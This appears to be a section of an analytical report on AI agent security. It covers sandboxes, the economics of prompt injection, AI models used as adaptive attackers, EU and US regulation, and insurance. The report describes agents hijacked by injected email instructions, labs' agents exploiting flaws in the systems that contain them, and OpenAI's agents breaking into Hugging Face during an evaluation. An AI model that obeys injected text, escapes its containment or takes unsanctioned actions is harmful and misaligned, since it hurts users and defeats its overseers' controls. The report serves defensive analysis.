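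Sandboxes can reduce the number of actions users have to approve. Anthropic said in October 2025 that Claude Code's optional sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that could do little harm. Fewer prompts should leave users with more attention for the ones that matter, though the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

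Customers can also remove the limits. Codex and Claude Code each have an option, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips approvals. In Codex, this option also turns off the sandbox, so a developer who uses it on a laptop with company credentials is relying almost entirely on the model to detect an attack.

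## How AI product security is expected to develop

Providers now ship sandboxes and approval prompts, along with options to turn them off. Ordinary software went through a similar stage that lasted about two decades, so its history gives some idea of what to expect.

### How long software security took

In the late 1990s, companies usually tested the security of their software by hiring specialists to attack the finished program. They fixed the flaws the specialists found, but the next version often contained more of the same kind. According to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, specialists then began to read source code and look for weaknesses in a program's overall structure, and later to assess how companies develop their software, as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) does.

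Large losses sped up the change. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division stopped adding features for about two months while some 8,500 employees took security training and searched their own code for flaws. Customers did not see quick results. In January 2003 the Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The company had released a fix six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Microsoft made its new development process compulsory in 2004, and other companies followed slowly.

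| Change | Early example | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development processes | Microsoft's security push, 2002 | First edition of BSIMM, covering nine companies, 2009 | 7 years |
| Browser sandboxes | Google's Chrome, 2008 | Mozilla's Firefox, about 2017 | 9 years |
| Cloud storage with public access blocked by default | Amazon launches its storage service, 2006 | Amazon applies the block to all new storage, April 2023 | 17 years |

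Browser designers assume that a malicious page will sometimes take over the part of the browser that displays it, so they use a sandbox to limit what that part can reach. Designers of secure AI agents assume that the model, too, will sometimes be taken over. Browsers still have flaws, but with sandboxes, an attacker now usually needs to combine several of them to take control of a computer.

Cloud companies divided security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer looks after accounts, settings and data. The division was sensible, but customers kept exposing private files by choosing the wrong settings. Amazon published advice and added warnings for years before it blocked public access to new storage unless the customer deliberately removed the block. Changing the default probably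 did more than the years of advice, which is a discouraging precedent for AI providers that ask customers to think carefully about what they connect.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most of this history applies to the harness, which is ordinary software. Reviewers can read its code, a fix stays in place, and a sandbox limits a hijacked agent much as it limits a hijacked web page. AI companies can also move faster because they don't have to invent these methods. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025 and offered a sandbox for it that October, although customers had to switch it on.

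The comparison fails for the model. Rescorla points out that programmers write ordinary software as rules, so it behaves fairly predictably in normal use. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can reliably predict its response to a new input, even one very similar to its training data. Microsoft's engineers could correct a dangerous line of code once they found it. No single line makes a language model follow instructions in a stranger's email, so the provider has to retrain the model, which may also change its responses to many other texts.

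Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to conventional software. A programmer can run the old attack against the corrected software, and if it fails once, it will normally keep failing. A model may respond differently to the same text each time, so a tester has to estimate how often the attack succeeds. Suppose an update raised the success rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would need about 2,300 independent trials of each version. That is feasible for one kind of attack, but a provider would have to repeat the test for many kinds whenever it changed the model.

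AI providers may also be under less pressure than Microsoft was in 2002. The worms had clearly caused the damage then, whereas few companies have been able to trace a loss to prompt injection. If providers wait for equally clear losses before improving security, the AI industry could repeat the slowest part of Microsoft's response.

### Steady reduction without a cure

OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both expect prompt injection to remain possible, but only OpenAI predicts that the risk from it will fall. OpenAI bases its optimism on advantages that outsiders lack. It can read its models' private reasoning, knows its own defences in detail and has a lot of computing power. It can also observe attacks across all its customers and use them to train the next version of its agent. OpenAI expects these advantages to reinforce each other and make attacks increasingly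 expensive.

A simple calculation shows why the cost matters even if attacks never stop working. Suppose a criminal sends one injection to n users, each attack succeeds with probability p, a success is worth v, and finding a text that works costs c. Ignoring other costs, the criminal makes a profit on average if

n × p × v > c

An attack that targets 10,000 users, succeeds against 0.1% of them and takes $500 from each victim earns $5,000 on average. It is profitable if finding a text that works costs $200, but not if better training raises that cost to $10,000. If customers then let their agents pay invoices as well, and each success becomes worth $5,000, the attack earns $50,000 on average and is profitable again. OpenAI's expectation is therefore reasonable for a fixed set of permissions, but providers keep giving agents more permissions.

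OpenAI's advantages are also available only to companies that keep their models private. The developer of an open-weight model has no exclusive access to its internals, because attackers can download the same model and test injections on it without anyone noticing.

David C is more cautious and says that developers can at best reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection attacks. He warns that a wave of breaches may follow if they build applications without these attacks in mind. He wants designers to put more effort into setting fixed limits on an agent's actions than into keeping malicious text out. He advises buyers to be wary of sellers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for those who understand how their product reduces the risk.

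### Better models on both sides

Researchers at Google DeepMind expect something like an arms race, because better models make better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues compared Gemini 4 Argon with weaker models as an attacker. Once it had tried the strategies in its library, it consulted the shared ranking more often than they did, and so concentrated sooner on texts that nearly worked. It was better at making the unwanted action look like a required step in the user's task, and at rewording a text to arouse less suspicion. Planning, coordination and careful writing are also what customers pay for, so a provider can't easily leave these skills out of a model.

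Criminals may not be able to use Argon this way for long without Google noticing, but they can run open-weight models privately. Rescorla reports that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the frontier. Google published its safety report on Argon in October 2026. If the lag stays the same, a model with roughly Argon's general ability will become available for anyone to download between April and October 2027. This is only a rough guide, because models with similar general ability can differ in how well they carry out attacks. But a company that connects an agent to its mail in 2026 and leaves the model unchanged should plan for attackers with models that capable.

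Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run the same attacker against later models. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found had very little success, even against an older Gemini model. A provider could therefore report improvement every year against an attacker that only it can use.

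Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should "perhaps not rely on model-hardening alone". OpenAI would probably agree, since it also uses its attacker's results to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The two companies differ mainly in how much they expect from further training. The evidence so far fits both views, because newer models resist known attacks much better but stronger attackers still break them.

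### Security mainly through design

Most of the improvement is expected to come from limiting what agents can do. Browsers are a precedent, because they became safer when their makers stopped relying on flawless code and ran web pages inside a sandbox. The pages still loaded, so users gave up very little. But designs that limit agents, such as CaMeL, can prevent an agent from finishing tasks that its users want done, which will make it much harder to sell.

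The security limits that inconvenience customers least will probably spread first. Coding agents lose little usefulness when restricted to a project folder, and a harness can prevent the agent from accessing credentials without the user noticing. Office agents that handle open-ended requests will be slower to change, because their usefulness depends on letting outside text affect their actions.

Some security specialists recommend removing capabilities altogether. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems argues for "defensive minimalism", which Help Net Security describes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. He wants companies to justify every plugin, long-lived credential and vendor connection they keep. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, he argues, but AI agents are cheap enough for attackers to use them to examine everyone's custom applications and forgotten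 web addresses. This would also affect companies that build their own AI agents, because an unusual in-house agent may have escaped attack so far only because nobody thought it worth studying.

### The one forecast with a date

Most of these predictions have no deadline. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection "for years to come", and Rescorla writes that attackers may keep their current advantage in finding software flaws "for some time". These statements honestly reflect the uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens in the next two years could prove them wrong.

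The NCSC's annual report makes a more specific forecast, although it concerns attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI products. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the report predicts that UK infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks in the next two years, probably from hostile states. The report covers the year to the end of August 2026, so the forecast runs to about late 2028.

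The same report gives a baseline for judging predictions about prompt injection. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attacks on applications open to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote access services. Prompt injection is not one of the four, although investigators could have recorded an email containing an injected prompt as phishing, or a hijacked agent as misuse of a valid account. If criminals turn to prompt injection as their older methods become harder, it should eventually appear in such counts, provided investigators look for it.

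### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI can also help defenders, and the best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and correctly repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. By June 2026, official advice treated the discovery of flaws by AI as routine. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, tells companies how to manage the extra risk from vulnerabilities that AI models discover.

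The method should work well on a harness, because a tool can rerun the attack after the repair to check whether it still works. The flaws that Elad Meged found in three companies' coding agents suggest that there are many flaws for such tools to find.

The results for models are less clear, because GPT-6 Astra improved much more against OpenAI's own automated attacker than against attacks from Gray Swan's contests. OpenAI calls its process a "rapid response loop" but does not say how many days usually pass between finding an attack and releasing a fix.

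That delay matters as much as the number of flaws found. In a steady state, the average number of known but unrepaired flaws is

L = λ × W

Here λ is the number of flaws found per month and W is the average time to repair one, in months. If a company's testers find four flaws a month and repairs take half a month, two flaws are open at any time. If AI raises the number found to 12 a month and repairs take just as long, six are open. Finding those flaws first helps customers only if the company repairs them before an attacker finds them too. When customers install a product themselves, they also have to install its repairs, and many had not installed Microsoft's fix when Slammer arrived.

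Attackers already use AI to work quickly. ITPro reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a group linked to China had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. According to Help Net Security, the US agency CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools by November 2026. Rescorla judges that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. This may be because an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade customers to install it.

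Automated testing has its own risks. In ten recommended practices published in October 2026, three US agencies advise using AI systems to attack a laboratory's controls only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible advice after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

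### Laws, agreements and official advice

Providers have commercial reasons to improve their security, but customers can't easily reward security they can't measure. Governments have responded with laws and voluntary measures, few of which involve anyone outside the provider testing the product by attacking it.

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, in stages from September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Mostly documents, plus the maker's own tests |
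| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Mostly documents, plus the provider's own tests |
| Illinois audits | Yes, from 2028 | AI developers | Depends on what the auditors do |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, with outside auditors |
| Five-country guidance, May 2026 | No | Organisations that build or use agents | Nothing |
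| NCSC advice, August 2026 | No | Organisations that build or run agents | Nothing |
| US incident practices, October 2026 | No | Mainly laboratories that train or test agents | Recommends attacking the laboratory's own controls |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach of these measures. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the first warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both periods begin only when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of what happened. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

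Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product depends partly on how the customer reaches it. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live*, the Act covers software supplied for use on the customer's device, along with any remote processing that the product needs and the manufacturer is responsible for. It excludes software that customers only use through a browser. An installed coding agent or AI browser should therefore be covered, as should a provider's phone app and the model on the provider's servers that answers the user. The same assistant would be outside the Act if the customer opened it in a browser tab, even though an email containing injected instructions could do the same damage.

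The reporting duty will not cover much of what researchers find. A flaw with no evidence of malicious exploitation doesn't have to be reported, so Anthropic, Google and GitHub could still pay a researcher for findings without disclosing them. Real attacks may also fall outside the duty, because the Act requires "reliable evidence" of exploitation and a successful prompt injection can look like an authorised action in the log. Lawyers could also dispute whether a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions is a vulnerability.

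The reporting duty fits attacks on suppliers much better. Mondaq gives the example of an attacker who takes over the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates, which closely resembles the attack on LiteLLM. The manufacturer must report to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team, and tell affected users. Over several years, these reports could give officials the counts of real attacks that are missing today, although the public may not see them.

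The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products with secure default settings, test them regularly, keep a risk assessment up to date and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Most manufacturers can assess their own compliance and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Browser makers, however, need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards.

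The Act's requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities will be awkward for AI providers, because OpenAI has publicly conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Regulators are unlikely to read the rule literally, since that would keep nearly every useful agent off the market. They could interpret it as covering only specific flaws, which would add little protection against injection. They could also require a provider to show that its harness contains the damage, which would favour designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

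The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements won't apply to products already on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers Of Connected Products*. For AI products, much will depend on whether replacing the model behind an existing app counts as a substantial modification. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national authorities will enforce the Act, so countries could at first answer that question differently.

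### The AI Act and the Commission's questions

The AI Act's cybersecurity duties cover fewer products. High-risk AI systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or output. Tools that screen job applicants count as high-risk, so this duty applies to instructions hidden in a CV. An ordinary mailbox assistant is usually not covered. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems such as screening tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws.

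Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to adequately protect the model and the computers it runs on. This duty mainly addresses theft and sabotage, so a provider could guard its model weights well and still sell an agent that an attacker can hijack by email.

The European Commission also requested information about security practices in 2026. Companies answer such requests in writing and decide how to describe themselves. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly. Customers would learn more from such an evaluation, especially if the evaluators attacked the model with its usual harness and defences in place.

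### Audits in the United States

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, but Illinois will require audits by law from 2028. A legal requirement is harder to drop when it becomes inconvenient, though either kind of audit could leave the product untested. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own policies does much the same work as one who prepares a SOC 2 report. Customers would learn far more from auditors who adapted their attacks to the product's defenses and could publish the results.

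### Guidance on agents

Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives before they use an agent for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. This is good advice because dropping a task removes the risk of an attacker hijacking it.

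The NCSC followed with more practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, blocking network connections by default where possible, and making sure someone can stop the agent immediately. The NCSC calls this interim advice and is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

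The advice is close to what the precedents would suggest, but it leaves most of the work to the organisation that runs the agent. A large bank can build a sandbox and monitor its agents around the clock, but a dentist's practice that buys an assistant to answer email can't, and will depend on the provider's defaults.

### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published the ten practices mentioned above, which cover incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because of an executive order about official language.

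The recommended practices for laboratories are demanding. They include expecting agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the systems that contain them, planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits, and starting a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. They also include testing the controls with human and AI attackers and working with outside auditors. These measures would be a real test of the laboratory's containment, but not of the products it sells.

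The agencies' practices also leave out prompt injection almost entirely. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. If a stranger's email makes an agent leak files, the agencies treat the leak as instructed, so it falls outside the document's scope. The distinction is logical, because a hijacked agent and an agent that departs from its task without outside prompting need different remedies. But customers will have to look elsewhere for advice on hijacked agents.

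The co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, objects that the document offers little guidance to organisations harmed by laboratories' agents. It recommends monitoring the model, harness, host computer and network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. It also tells laboratories to withdraw only the credentials they control, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest. The gap he describes is real, although his company sells security services to such organisations.

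According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will update its main guide to incident response to cover attacks on AI systems, and it may add a second part on misuse and malfunction. Although the October practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A laboratory that ignored them could then find it harder to defend itself in court.

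### Contracts and insurance

Customers can use contracts to demand what the law doesn't require. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and each vendor's responsibilities. Such terms would bind only the companies that sign them, and a small customer has little power to change a large provider's standard contract. A government or a large bank has that power, and a provider that builds better logs for one such customer may find it cheaper to supply them to everyone.

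The most useful contract terms would be specific. A contract could require the provider to report a suspected hijacking within three days, keep the agent's logs for a year and allow the customer to attack its own installation, which would test the product as the customer uses it. A general promise to follow "industry best practice" would be nearly useless, since the industry hasn't agreed on what that is.

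Slow purchasing can also delay security improvements. According to Help Net Security, a draft by the Cloud Security Alliance lists it among the hardest problems for companies facing automated attacks, citing buying processes that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. A long security review protects against careless purchases, but it may also keep the company on an older, weaker model for months after the provider releases a better one.

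After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers refused to sell cyber insurance to companies that didn't use multifactor authentication, and companies that had ignored years of advice began to use it. Insurers could make similar demands about AI agents, such as separate credentials or approval for payments. They usually rely on questionnaires, which check paperwork rather than the systems themselves, but they have good reason to verify the answers because they pay the claims.

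Some insurers have so far preferred to exclude the risk. In January 2026, standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available to American insurers. These exclusions are optional, and they don't apply to cyber insurance, which has its own wording and is more likely to cover a data theft. But a company whose AI agent harms somebody else could find that neither its provider nor its insurer will pay. Exclusions give customers a reason to be careful but don't show them which precautions work. Insurers can't offer a discount for good precautions until they have recorded enough losses to know how much those precautions reduce them.
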